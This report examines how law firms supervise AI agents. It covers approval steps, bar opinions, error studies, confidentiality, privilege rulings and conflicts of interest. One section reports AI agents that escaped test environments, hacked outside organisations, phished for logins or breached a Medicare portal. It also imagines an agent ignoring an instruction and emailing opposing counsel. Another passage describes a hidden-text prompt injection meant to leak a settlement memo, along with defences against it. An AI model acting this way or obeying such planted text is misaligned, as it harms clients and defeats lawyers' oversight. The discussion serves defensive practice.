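The approval step fits the example best, because the firm wants to send engagement letters to people it has decided to represent. It works reliably only if the software blocks the letter until the lawyer approves it, because an instruction to "ask before sending" depends on the agent following it. A permission limit avoids this weakness, but somebody then has to send every letter by hand, and the limit doesn't control what the agent writes in the chat.

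The notice is still useful because of that gap. The Oregon State Bar suggests that each such conversation should automatically alert a responsible lawyer, who can promptly check whether it created a lawyer-client relationship or triggered other duties. The lawyer can then take the case forward or tell the person the firm will not represent them. Trained staff may do this review. The Oregon State Bar also advises a lawyer to interview each prospective client before going ahead, partly because a chatbot may not notice that someone is too distressed to make a sound decision about hiring a lawyer.

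If the firm learns of the letter on Monday and doesn't want the case, an email saying the letter was sent by mistake may not be enough. Under Model Rule 1.16, a lawyer who ends a representation must take reasonable steps to protect the client's interests, such as giving notice and allowing time to find another lawyer. With three days left, the firm should at least tell her about the deadline, and it may have to file the claim itself.

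The log becomes important when the firm needs to know whether this was the only letter. Thomson Reuters warns that an agent with badly set permissions can keep exposing client data until somebody notices, and letters could keep going out in the same way. If the agent has been sending them for a month, the log may be the quickest way to find the other recipients before their deadlines pass.

### How much checking is enough

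An approval step protects a client only if the lawyer checks the work before approving it. ABA Formal Opinion 512 sets no fixed amount of checking, because the right amount depends on the tool and the task. It allows less checking when a tool was designed for legal practice or does a discrete task such as generating ideas, particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on its results. The Mississippi Bar copied this passage into its Opinion 267 and told lawyers to "trust but verify".

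The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argued that this allowance is wrong because vendors constantly update their models and settings, so a lawyer's experience with a tool last week may not predict how it performs today. Opinion 512 itself describes generative AI as "a rapidly moving target". The article recommends treating any output that may affect legal advice, a court filing or a client's rights as unverified until a lawyer has confirmed it.

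A lawyer's experience with a tool can mislead even when the tool stays the same. If one answer in six is flawed, a lawyer who asks five questions has about a 40% chance of receiving no flawed answers (5/6 to the fifth power). The chance of noticing none is higher, because a lawyer who trusts the tool checks fewer of its answers.

The National Law Review also criticised the opinion's example of contract review. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if the tool's summaries of a subset prove accurate. The opinion doesn't address how important the contracts are, how much harm a missed clause could do, or whether the subset is representative. The vendor may also change the software between the test and the full review.

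The size of the subset also matters. If a lawyer checks 30 randomly chosen summaries out of 500 and finds no mistakes, as many as around 45 of the 500 could still be wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be acceptable for sorting old leases before storing them. It is much less acceptable in a company takeover, where a single contract that lets a major customer leave could change the price.

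The reply to this criticism is that checking everything removes the benefit. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to read each contract, reading all 500 takes about 167 hours, and a firm that has to do this anyway gains little from the summaries. Approvals raise the same problem. If an agent proposes 60 actions a day, a lawyer who spends two minutes on each needs two hours, and one who spends ten seconds on each is hardly reviewing them.

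*From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), by the legal software vendor Filevine in the National Law Review, proposes that firms set limits before an agent starts work. It describes lawyers who check an agent's work afterwards as "exhausted by reactive checking". Under this proposal, agents could do routine administration alone. They could also draft research memos, demand letters and medical chronologies, which a lawyer would verify against linked sources. They could not conduct final settlement negotiations, appear in court or decide a strategy that might end a case. A person would have to approve any email to a client, an opposing lawyer or a court before an agent could send it.

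Filevine has a commercial interest in making agents look manageable, but its proposal is practical, and the rule on emails would have stopped the engagement letter from going out. The proposal's risk categories are less convincing. It treats intake routing as low-risk on the grounds that it involves no legal judgment, yet in Oregon's example the harm comes from intake.

Both sides, including the National Law Review's critic, want lawyers to verify according to risk. They differ mainly on whether a familiar tool deserves less checking. For an agent, the answer should probably depend on whether the firm can reverse a mistake. If an agent has filed documents correctly for six months, the firm can reasonably check only a sample of its filing, because someone can move a misplaced document later. But six months of correct filing is a weak reason to let the agent email opposing lawyers unchecked.

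Lawyers have the least room to rely on past experience with an AI tool when it produces citations. The Alabama State Bar expects lawyers to verify all legal analysis and citations that AI produces, according to the National Law Review. Some courts have adopted binding rules. LexBlog (2026) reported that since 1 June 2026, lawyers in New York's state courts have had to verify independently that their filings contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other false information, though they need not disclose their use of AI. In Florida, a lawyer's signature on a pleading now counts as a statement that the lawyer has verified its legal authorities, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*. Courts were already sanctioning lawyers for false citations, and these rules make it harder for lawyers to defend themselves by arguing that the tool had always been reliable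 before.

Even thorough checking of documents misses much of what an agent does. Meyers and Adler (2026), in *Who supervises the system?*, argued that lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions" and not just an answer. A lawyer who reads a finished motion can check the cases it cites, but can't tell from the motion whether the agent skipped a folder of emails because it misread the folder's name. To catch that, the lawyer needs a list of what the agent searched and what it left out.

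Bar guidance mostly assumes that a lawyer will look at important work before it takes effect. Regulators may accept other arrangements, and the solicitors' regulator in England has already licensed a firm that delivers its services through AI.

### Whether lawyers catch the errors

The case for approval steps depends on lawyers noticing mistakes when they review. The evidence covers legal research and drafting much better than it covers agents.

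The best-known measurement of errors is *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study in which Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford asked commercial research tools more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on at least 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, a general-purpose model without access to a legal database, on 43%. Opinion 512 cites this study, and the National Law Review's critic thought its figures undercut the opinion's allowance for legal tools.

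A Thomson Reuters spokesman objected that the Stanford researchers had first tested Ask Practical Law AI when they should have used the Westlaw tool, as Lerner reported for Law360 Pulse. The researchers replied that the company had denied them access to it. When they later tested the Westlaw tool, it performed worse than Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis said its internal research showed a lower rate. All these products have changed since 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current error rates. The definition is still useful for reviewers because some of the flawed answers cited real cases that did not support the point, and a lawyer who only confirms that a case exists would miss them.

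*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with no AI. The tools were Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before it answers, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by roughly 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

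Students' work with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, but o1-preview introduced some that the students did not remove. Their review was therefore not a complete safeguard, and the number of hallucinations it missed depended on the tool. The trial also weakens the claim that checking cancels out the time AI saves, because the students worked faster with AI even with whatever checking they did. They may have checked less than a lawyer would, since they had no client to protect or judge to answer to.

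Neither study tested how well lawyers supervise an agent. The students were producing their own documents, which encourages closer reading than reviewing a queue of proposed actions. Researchers could test supervision directly by planting mistakes in such a queue, such as a letter to the wrong recipient, and counting how many the lawyers stopped. They could also vary the length of the queue to see when lawyers begin to approve items without reading them.

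Practical experience is also limited, at least in England. Bajina's *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?* reports that in April 2026 the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, found no evidence that anyone was using agentic AI in legal practice. American surveys report some use, but they do not measure how often a reviewer catches an agent's mistake.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

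A lawyer's approval protects a client only if the agent waits for it. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which general-purpose agents exceeded limits people had set or assumed. OpenAI disclosed a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models left the test environment and hacked into outside organisations, according to the Law Gazette's *Do solicitors need a new type of insurance*. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that models from both companies had broken into other companies' software and emailed people to steal their login details.

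Anthropic later added a fourth incident and explained what had happened in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and continued their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal this.

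These incidents are weak evidence about how often a legal agent would misbehave, because none involved a legal product and Anthropic's models were being tested on their hacking skills, which is far from anything a law firm would ask for. They are better evidence of how an agent can fail. An agent may pursue its goal past a boundary that its operators thought was secure, and one wrong setting can turn a practice exercise into a real intrusion.

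An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In *The rogue agent breach of Medicare highlights the importance of AI literacy*, McNaught (2026) thought the breach showed that the legal profession's focus on faulty citations was too narrow. A lawyer who checks every case in a brief may still not know which systems the firm's agent can reach.

In Legal Futures' *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (2026), Tom Sorell, Josh Kelsall and Maria Liakata asked what it means for legal practice when AI agents bend or break rules. In their view, developers of general-purpose models have not prioritised rule-following in training, which has led to "rogue" behaviour. This matters because some lawyers prefer these models to specialised legal products. Their main example is Zack Shapiro, an American mergers lawyer who adapted Anthropic's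 Claude to a personal "playbook", based partly on Claude's analysis of their earlier conversations. With the playbook, Claude researches the law, compares successive versions of a contract and drafts replies in Shapiro's style. Shapiro says this saves the cost of the several associates who would otherwise do the work.

The night before a deal was due to close, the buyer's lawyers demanded changes to several key terms. Shapiro gave Claude the purchase agreement, the seller's disclosures and the demand letter. Within minutes, Claude found that two of the demands contradicted statements the buyer had already confirmed and that a third would have weakened the buyer's own protection. The two sides then exchanged emails through the evening.

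Claude prepares drafts for Shapiro to review and approve, which probably satisfies even Florida's proposed ban on negotiation by agents. However, the review relies on one tired person late at night, with no associate who might notice a mistake. Shapiro also sees the frequent release of better models as an advantage over legal products, but critics of Opinion 512 argue that because tools change often, past experience with one is a poor reason to check it less.

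The risk would rise if Shapiro also let Claude send the emails. The firm can use a playbook to instruct an agent never to write to the buyer's lawyers without approval, but an agent with the goal of closing the deal by midnight might ignore that instruction and send them a revised agreement. A permission limit in the email system would still stop the message. The firm should also keep the log where the agent cannot edit it, so that a lawyer who suspects the agent has done more than it was allowed to can rely on the record.

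## How does client confidentiality apply to an agent with access to a firm's files?

An AI agent that can search all of a law firm's files may breach client confidentiality while following a lawyer's instructions, for example by putting one client's secret into a letter written for another client. Limits on what the agent can send cover only part of this risk, so the firm also has to decide what the agent can read.

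### What the duty protects

Under the comments to Model Rule 1.6, the duty of confidentiality covers information from any source, including what a witness says about the client. It can also cover facts that sound harmless, such as the date someone first called a divorce lawyer. New York's version is narrower, protecting information that is privileged, that would probably embarrass or harm the client, or that the client has asked the lawyer to keep confidential.

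The duty of confidentiality continues after the work ends, so it covers closed files that an agent finds in a document store. Rule 1.18 gives prospective clients similar protection, and what they disclose may also disqualify the firm from acting against them.

Under the comments, the duty of confidentiality also covers statements that don't contain protected information but could reasonably lead an outsider to it. For example, telling one of a building's two tenants that "another tenant pays much less" reveals something about the other's rent. Colleagues in a firm may usually share client information with each other unless the client has told them to restrict it. A lawyer also has implied authority to disclose what the work requires, such as the client's offer in a negotiation.

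It is less clear whether a lawyer reveals information by entering it into software when no outsider reads it. Bar bodies mostly avoid this question and ask how likely the information is to reach someone who shouldn't have it. Rule 1.6(c) requires reasonable efforts to prevent such disclosure. According to the comments, what is reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure is without more safeguards, and how much those safeguards would cost and interfere with the lawyer's work. Restricting an agent to one client's files does well on these factors because many firms' document systems can already limit access by matter.

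The State Bar of California expects lawyers to look beyond a vendor's marketing. They may need to consult a security expert and read the terms of use and privacy policy, which a user can accept just by using the product. An agent with continuing access to client data needs closer scrutiny than a chatbot that receives one prompt at a time.

### When the client has to consent

ABA Formal Opinion 512 has a stricter rule for "self-learning" tools, which learn from what users enter. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the client's matter into one. The ABA's ethics committee was concerned about leaks even where only one firm uses the tool. For example, a lawyer might enter one client's information, and the tool could later reproduce it for a colleague on another matter. The colleague, who may not know where it came from, might then share it with a different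 client or file it in court.

Zuva, which sells contract-analysis software, quotes the ABA committee's disclosure requirements in its commentary *ABA Formal Opinion 512*. The lawyer must tell the client why they are using the AI tool, what kinds of client information it will disclose, how others might use that information against the client, and how the tool will help with the matter. The committee considered boilerplate wording in an engagement letter insufficient. A standard clause can hardly provide these details, since the client usually signs the letter before anyone knows which documents the matter will involve. For example, an inventor who agrees to "the use of AI tools" would not learn from that phrase that a tool might reproduce their unpublished invention for a competitor's lawyer.

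Zuva doubts that these explanations help clients much. When its founders sold their previous company, Kira, in 2021, the buyer's law firm notified them that it would use Kira's own cloud-based AI product to review their contracts. Zuva's chief executive found the notice useless and doubted that a fuller one would have been better. But he was not the law firm's client and already knew the product well, so his experience is weak evidence about clients who have never heard of it.

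The consent rule does not cover a service that does not learn from a firm's data, and many providers now promise this by contract. In Zuva's example, OpenAI trained on conversations in the consumer version of ChatGPT unless the user opted out, but not on data from its business products or developer interface. Most legal products built on OpenAI's models use the developer interface, so lawyers can probably use many of them without this specific consent.

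Lawyers must assess whether client information could reach the wrong people inside or outside the firm. A provider that promises not to train on the data may still store it, and could lose it in a breach or receive a subpoena for it. A firm may also train a model on its own old documents. Zuva warned that even saved prompts can leak information if lawyers write one client's facts into them and reuse them on other matters.

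The consent rule has a gap when it is applied to agents. Some agents keep notes between tasks, for example to record how a partner likes letters laid out. These notes can carry one client's facts into another client's work, which is the result the committee feared. This can happen even though the underlying model has learned nothing and the vendor could truthfully say that it does not train on client data. California's test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on learning. A lawyer there needs informed consent before entering a client's confidential information into any generative AI product that may present material risks to confidentiality or security.

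### What standing access adds

A firm may give an agent access to its email, messages, calendars and client files for months. California's guidance addresses agents directly and uses mandatory language. The Oregon State Bar wrote about chatbots for marketing and intake, but relied on the same confidentiality rule that governs a firm's internal agents.

| What an agent adds | State Bar of California | Oregon State Bar |
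|---|---|---|
| Standing access to email and files | Limit the agent's access and monitor it | Confirm that the information is reasonably secure, which may include encrypting it |
| Memory across matters | Configure the agent to protect confidentiality, including between matters | Keep each client's information separate and out of training; have a lawyer approve anything the chatbot learns autonomously |
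| Transfers to other software | Allow no autonomous transmission outside the firm without safeguards and human review | Investigate the companies behind the product; protect client information from unauthorised systems, including other chatbots |
| Hostile instructions hidden in documents | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |

Transfers of client information are easy to overlook because they can happen without anyone writing a message. An agent that arranges a client's medical examination may give the client's name and the doctor's speciality to a scheduling service, which may store them with another company. The Oregon State Bar warns that connected software can reveal protected information to companies in ways that the chatbot vendor's policies don't mention.

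A language model receives both the lawyer's request and the document as text, so it may mistake a sentence in the document for an instruction. Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document, which security researchers call prompt injection. Suppose the other side in a lawsuit hands over 4,000 pages, and one page contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI system to email the firm's latest settlement memo to an outside address. A lawyer sees a blank space, but the agent may read the instruction and follow it.

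This attack works only if the agent reads an outsider's text, has access to something secret and can send information out. Reading the other side's documents is part of the job, so a firm has to restrict the agent's access to secrets or its ability to send them out. For example, it could have the agent review the 4,000 pages without access to the settlement file or to email. The firm should also block the agent from opening arbitrary web addresses, because an agent can leak a secret by including it in an address it visits, and a lawyer who reviews outgoing emails would not see this.

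California's requirement of human review before information leaves the firm would help against the email, as would the lawyer approval that Oregon recommends for a chatbot's autonomous actions. Prompt injection is well known among security specialists, so a firm that connected an agent to its files without considering it would struggle to show that its efforts were reasonable under Rule 1.6(c).

### A fact from the wrong file

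Suppose a firm represents a pharmacy and a restaurant that rent space from the same landlord. Last year, the landlord cut the pharmacy's rent from $52 to $41 per square foot, on condition that the pharmacy keep the new rent secret. The restaurant's lawyer now asks the firm's agent to draft a letter requesting a lower rent. The agent searches the firm's files for the landlord's name, finds the pharmacy's agreement and writes that the landlord "recently accepted $41 from the pharmacy next door".

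The firm has probably not broken Rule 1.6(a) yet, because the information is still inside the firm. The lawyer checks the figure against the agreement, finds it correct and approves the draft. This kind of review can catch an invented fact, but the problem here is where the figure came from.

The lawyer breaches confidentiality when emailing the draft to the restaurant's owner for comments. The pharmacy has not consented, and the lawyer has no implied authority because the disclosure does not help carry out the pharmacy's own representation. A second disclosure occurs when the letter reaches the landlord. The landlord may then accuse the pharmacy of breaking its promise and try to restore the old rent.

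Deleting the pharmacy's name from the letter would not help if the landlord could still identify the tenant. Even asking for $41 in a letter without giving a reason could violate Rule 1.8(b), which forbids a lawyer to use a client's information to that client's disadvantage without informed consent.

Nobody at the firm intended the disclosure, so a disciplinary agency would probably focus on what the firm had done to prevent it. Instructing the agent never to use other clients' information would be a weak defence, because the agent might see the pharmacy's agreement as useful evidence of local rents and not recognise it as another client's information.

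A better design limits the agent's access for each task. When the lawyer starts the letter, the firm's system gives the agent temporary access to only the restaurant's matter. The search tool excludes other matters before it returns results, and the agent's notes stay in the restaurant's file when the task ends. The draft also links each fact to its source, so the lawyer can see whether any came from another matter.

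An agent's access to files should depend on the matter as well as the lawyer using it. Giving the agent the same permissions as the lawyer is a common shortcut, but it fails if she acts for two tenants in separate matters. She can open both files because she knows to keep them apart, but an agent with her permissions could still combine them.

Keeping clients' files separate makes it harder for an agent to use the firm's earlier work. Zuva objected that most large firms leave their document systems open by default and that lawyers routinely adapt agreements from other clients' files, and asked why Opinion 512 is stricter about AI. One answer is that a lawyer who reuses an old lease usually knows whose it was and takes out the figures, while an agent may draw on dozens of files for one paragraph. A firm can keep much of the benefit by giving its agents a library of old documents with the clients'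 details removed.

### Privilege is narrower than confidentiality

Attorney-client privilege covers only confidential communications between a lawyer and client made to get legal advice, while the duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything in the client's file. For example, a firm must keep a pharmacy client's lease confidential, but a court could still order the pharmacy to produce it, because a contract with a landlord is not a request for legal advice.

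A client may also lose the privilege when no lawyer has breached a duty, for example by showing her lawyer's advice to a friend, even though the information was hers to share. The work product doctrine, a related protection, covers material prepared for litigation and is harder to lose.

An agent's mistake may affect both the duty of confidentiality and the privilege. When an agent accidentally sends a privileged memo to the other side in a federal case, Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) preserves the privilege only if the privilege holder took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to correct it. Good limits on the agent's access therefore help protect the privilege as well as the lawyer.

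### A defendant's conversations with Claude

The best-known decision on AI and privilege concerns a client who used a chatbot on his own. Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and it was clear that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. He later shared the reports with his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, and prosecutors asked the court to rule that they could read the documents.

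Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, granted the request on 10 February 2026 and explained his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Claude is not a lawyer, so the exchanges were not communications between a client and his lawyer, and this alone defeated the claim of privilege. The exchanges were also not confidential, because the privacy policy that Claude's users accepted said that Anthropic collected what they typed and what Claude answered, used both for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

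Rakoff thought it was a closer question whether Heppner had sought legal advice, because his lawyers said he had used Claude to talk to them. But they had not directed him to use it, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. The documents could not become privileged because he later shared them with his lawyers. If Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege over it by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

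The work product claim failed because the lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents, which did not reflect their strategy at the time. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier decision from the same court, *Shih v. Petal Card*, which had extended work product protection to material prepared without a lawyer's direction.

In the ruling, Rakoff applied ordinary privilege rules that don't depend on the technology. The law firm Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) therefore calls it an overstatement to conclude, as some commentators did, that any use of generative AI in a legal matter waives privilege. Better contract terms would probably have helped Heppner on confidentiality, but he still would not have been consulting a lawyer.

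Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might "arguably" have worked like a trained professional who acts as the lawyer's agent. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant who was helping a law firm advise its client. A firm that runs its own agent should be in a stronger position than Heppner, since a lawyer directs the work and the vendor's contract can forbid the vendor from training on the firm's data or disclosing it. Still, Rakoff's comment was tentative and did not decide the case. He also relied on the view that privileges require "a trusting human relationship", which would make it harder to compare software to an accountant.

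### A different result in Michigan

On the day that Rakoff ruled from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a litigant's use of ChatGPT. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment lawsuit, and the companies she was suing demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) denied the request because it came too late, and held that even if it had been on time, the material was protected work product.

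The companies argued that Warner had given up this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that work product loses its protection only if someone discloses it to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. He added that generative AI programs "are tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Patti relied on a civil procedure rule that protects material prepared by a party or the party's representative, and Warner was representing herself. Patti also cited authority that voluntary disclosure to an outsider waives attorney-client privilege, which is consistent with Rakoff's reasoning. But the judges treated the AI company differently. Above the Law, a legal news site, noted that Rakoff considered whether the service kept the user's material and trained on it, while Patti did not. A later judge who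 considers that question might still protect the material, since a company can keep a copy without an opponent seeing it.

In *Attorneys Weigh In on Work Product, Attorney-Client Privilege in the AI Age*, Mealey's asked lawyers about these two rulings and a third, *Morgan v. V2X*, from the federal court in Colorado. All three come from trial courts, so other judges are free to disagree. In *Talking to AI Could Talk You Out of Attorney-Client Privilege*, Syracuse, Goldrich and colleagues (2026) saw no reason the result in *Heppner* could not extend to civil cases. They also warned that *Warner* would not normally protect what a client tells a lawyer once the client has shared it with an AI system.

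Clients' own agents could make this problem worse. If a client lets an agent manage her email, the agent may read her lawyer's advice without her thinking about it. The courts in *Heppner* and *Warner* dealt with people who chose to type their information into a chatbot, so it is uncertain whether an agent's automatic reading would waive the privilege.

Syracuse and colleagues argue that New York's version of Rule 1.6(c) requires lawyers to take reasonable measures to keep a client from accidentally losing privilege, because the client also participates in the representation. This stretches a rule that mainly restrains lawyers and the people who work for them. A lawyer's duty to explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions is a firmer basis for warning clients about that risk. If a client wants to use AI, Syracuse and colleagues suggest that the lawyer and client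 agree on a product and settings that would preserve privilege.

### Recording calls with AI

Many meeting programs can record, transcribe and summarise a call, and an agent may be able to start the recording by itself. New York law lets people record their own calls without telling the other participants, but ethics guidance generally forbids lawyers from doing this. *Is Your AI Meeting Assistant an Ethics Violation Waiting to Happen* (2026), a post on the ethics blog The Law for Lawyers Today, explains that people expect a lawyer to take notes but may speak differently if they know software is recording every word, and that a secret recording takes away that choice.

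In *Formal Opinion 2025-6* (December 2025), the New York City Bar Association told lawyers to obtain informed consent before using AI to record conversations with clients, according to 2Civility, the website of the Illinois Supreme Court's professionalism commission. Its *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (5 August 2026) covers audio and video calls with people who are not clients. Lawyers may use AI to record, transcribe and summarise these calls with permission, but the association cautioned that they should not always do so, as Law360 reported in *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls*.

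Recording an interview with a witness could backfire. In *Warner*, Patti also refused to order the release of two reports on the employer's internal investigation, after satisfying himself that no witness had given in-house lawyers a statement that was recorded or transcribed word for word. He regarded a lawyer's interview notes as protected because they reflect the lawyer's thinking. An AI transcript contains the witness's exact words and little of the lawyer's thinking, so an opponent would have a better argument for obtaining it. An AI summary is harder to classify because software determined what to include.

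Recordings of client calls are also confidential, and the firm has to protect them. If a meeting tool automatically emails its summary to everyone on the invitation, it may send an opposing lawyer the private advice a client received after that lawyer left the call. A firm should turn this feature off or require a lawyer to approve the list of recipients.

Clients are not subject to lawyers' conduct rules and may record their own lawyers. Opinion 2025-6 recommends that a lawyer who knows a client is recording a call with an AI tool explain the disadvantages. Syracuse and colleagues think it best to raise this when the client signs the engagement letter. Their sample clause bars both sides from using AI to record or summarise their conversations without advance consent. It also bars them from relying on legal advice in an AI summary until both have checked its accuracy.

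## Can an AI agent create a conflict of interest?

An AI agent can create a conflict of interest for a law firm, even though the conflict rules bind lawyers and the agent has no clients of its own. It can do this by collecting information the firm would have been better off without, or by passing information across a barrier inside the firm. It is less clear whether a firm has a conflict when its opponent uses the same vendor's agent. Clinicians rarely face conflicts of this kind. Their main risk is that a company pays to influence what the software recommends.

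### The rules an agent can engage

When a lawyer's duties to two current clients conflict, Model Rule 1.7 often allows the lawyer to represent both if each gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. But a lawyer may not represent both sides of the same lawsuit, even with their consent.

Under Rule 1.9, a lawyer who once defended a landlord over a broken staircase needs the landlord's written consent to sue him over the same staircase. Even in an unrelated case, she may not use what she learned from him to his disadvantage unless it has become generally known.

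Rule 1.10 usually imputes one lawyer's conflict to everyone in the firm. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1285* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer whose firm represents towns and cities and who wants to defend poor people in criminal court. The lawyer may do so, but will have a conflict if the firm represents a municipality that is or was a party to the case. Under the ABA's version of Rule 1.10, if a newly hired lawyer brings a conflict from a previous firm, the new firm can avoid imputation by setting up a screen that keeps the lawyer away from the matter and its files. Some states allow screening less readily.

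Rule 1.18 is more lenient about people who consult a lawyer but never hire one. The firm can still act against them unless it received information that could significantly harm them in the matter. An intake agent can easily collect such information because it asks strangers about their legal problems.

### An intake agent that learns too much

Suppose the woman who fell on the staircase describes her accident to the firm's agent on Friday evening, and this time the agent sends no engagement letter. She mentions that she had drunk two glasses of wine and that she would settle for $15,000 because her rent is overdue. On Monday she hires another lawyer, and her landlord asks the firm to defend him.

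Two Oregon State Bar opinions from February 2026 cover most of this situation. One applies Rule 1.18 to information that people give a chatbot. The other, *Advance Waiver of Prospective Client Conflicts* (2026), explains how to decide whether a firm can act against someone who consulted it. It concerns a conversation with a human lawyer, but its steps also work for an agent.

The firm must first decide whether the woman was a prospective client. Under the comments to Model Rule 1.18, a person has consulted a lawyer if the lawyer's advertising invites details about a possible case without a clear warning and the person supplies them. An agent that asks "What happened?" probably meets this test. The landlord's interests are plainly adverse to hers in the same dispute.

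The next question is whether the firm received "disqualifying information". Oregon's rules do not define what could be significantly harmful, so the opinion uses factors from *Besang v. Intel*, a 2023 federal case in which the judge refused to remove Intel's lawyers. They include whether the information is public, whether the other side would probably get it anyway when the parties exchange evidence, whether it reveals motives, strategies or weaknesses, and whether it could affect settlement offers. The date of the fall is harmless under this test. The wine is a weakness in her case, although the landlord's lawyers would probably question her about it under oath. The $15,000 figure is the worst disclosure because it shows the landlord how little he needs to offer.

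The firm can then defend the landlord only under one of two exceptions. The first applies if both the woman and the landlord give informed consent in writing, but her new lawyer would almost certainly advise her to refuse. The second applies if the lawyer who received the information took reasonable measures to avoid learning more than was needed to decide whether to take the case, and the firm promptly screens that lawyer and promptly notifies the woman in writing.

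This second exception assumes that a lawyer heard the story. If nobody has opened the transcript by Monday, the firm could argue that no lawyer has received anything and lock the file. However, the Oregon State Bar refers to lawyers receiving disqualifying information "through a chatbot", which suggests that whatever the agent collects counts as received by the firm. In that case, the agent's design matters most. If the agent was designed to gather the whole story, including what the visitor would accept, the firm will struggle to show that it took reasonable measures, and a screen set up on Monday won't help. The firm would have to turn the landlord away, or risk a court order removing it from the case after he has paid for months of work.

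The engagement letter would make things worse. If it made the woman a current client, Rule 1.7 would bar the firm from defending the landlord against her, even with consent. Courts also tend not to let a firm drop one client to take a more attractive one, and Rule 1.9 would still protect her as a former client.

### Checking for conflicts before asking for the story

The Oregon State Bar advises lawyers to limit the first consultation to what they need to decide whether to take the case, such as the names of the parties and the general subject. An intake agent should therefore ask who is involved, check those names against the firm's records, and ask what happened only if the check finds no conflict. It should also interrupt visitors who start telling their story before the check is finished, since many people will type it into the first box they see.

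A name check can miss a conflict. The woman may know her landlord as "Mr. Ross", while the firm's records list only the company that owns the building. An agent could look up the owner in public property records, which a busy receptionist might not do. It also must not reveal what it finds. If it says "We cannot help with claims against Mr. Ross", she learns that he may be a client, so a neutral refusal that names nobody is safer.

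The firm should record her name as soon as the conversation ends. The Oregon State Bar recommends entering names into the conflict system promptly, and delay matters more with an agent because the agent works when the office is closed. If the firm doesn't enter Friday's visitors until Monday afternoon, a partner may already have spent an hour with the landlord that morning. The lawyer who reviews the agent's conversations should also see only the names at first, because a partner who reads every transcript will learn disqualifying information about many people and may be screened from many cases.

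Some firms may prefer an advance waiver, in which the visitor agrees that nothing she discloses will stop the firm from acting for someone else. The Oregon opinion considers a person who signs such a waiver during a consultation with a lawyer. It assumes the waiver is enforceable but still requires the new client's written consent. A pop-up box on a website is much weaker evidence of informed consent, especially from someone in pain who thinks she is about to get help. Under the comments to Model Rule 1.18, the firm may use what she disclosed against her only if the agreement expressly allows it.

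Intake agents may also attract people who consult firms only to disqualify them from representing an opponent, a practice lawyers call taint-shopping. A wealthy spouse planning a divorce can already do this by visiting every good divorce lawyer in town. With his own software, he could send confidential information to forty intake agents in an evening. The comments to Rule 1.18 deny protection to anyone who contacts a lawyer for this purpose, but the firm has to prove the purpose. A log showing that the same text reached several firms within minutes would help.

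### One agent on both sides of a screen

A screen traditionally works by restricting people. Suppose a lawyer who defended a hospital against its nurses moves to a firm that represents nurses in the same dispute. The new firm blocks her access to the case files and tells her colleagues not to discuss the case with her. She then asks the firm's agent to organise her notes on negotiating with hospitals. The agent saves a reminder that this hospital's insurer usually settles just before trial, and a week later shows it to a colleague who is preparing the nurses' demand. The screen has failed, even though the lawyer and her colleague have never spoken about the case.

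An agent's conflicts probably do not spread through the firm as a lawyer's would. Under the comments to Rule 1.10, the conflicts of paralegals and secretaries are not imputed to the rest of the firm, although the firm should ordinarily screen them from the matter. According to Ezel's *New York City Bar Ethics Opinions*, the New York City Bar Association took a similar view of summer clerks, interns and law graduates who are not yet licensed, concluding that their earlier jobs do not create an imputed conflict for the firm that hires them. By the same reasoning, an agent that worked on the hospital's side would not automatically disqualify the firm, but the firm would have to keep what the agent learned there away from the nurses' case.

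The Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations' *Joint Formal Opinion 2024-200* (2024) comes closest to discussing this problem. It warns that language models may lack the "ethical walls" that law offices use, and so may use information from one representation in another, in breach of Rules 1.7 and 1.9. It recommends keeping confidential information out of any AI system that lacks adequate protections. This advice mostly concerns confidentiality, and it doesn't help a firm whose system is secure against outsiders but open to everyone inside. The opinion also recommends applying Rule 5.3 "with the same force" where AI can function like a human, which would support screening an agent as a firm screens a paralegal.

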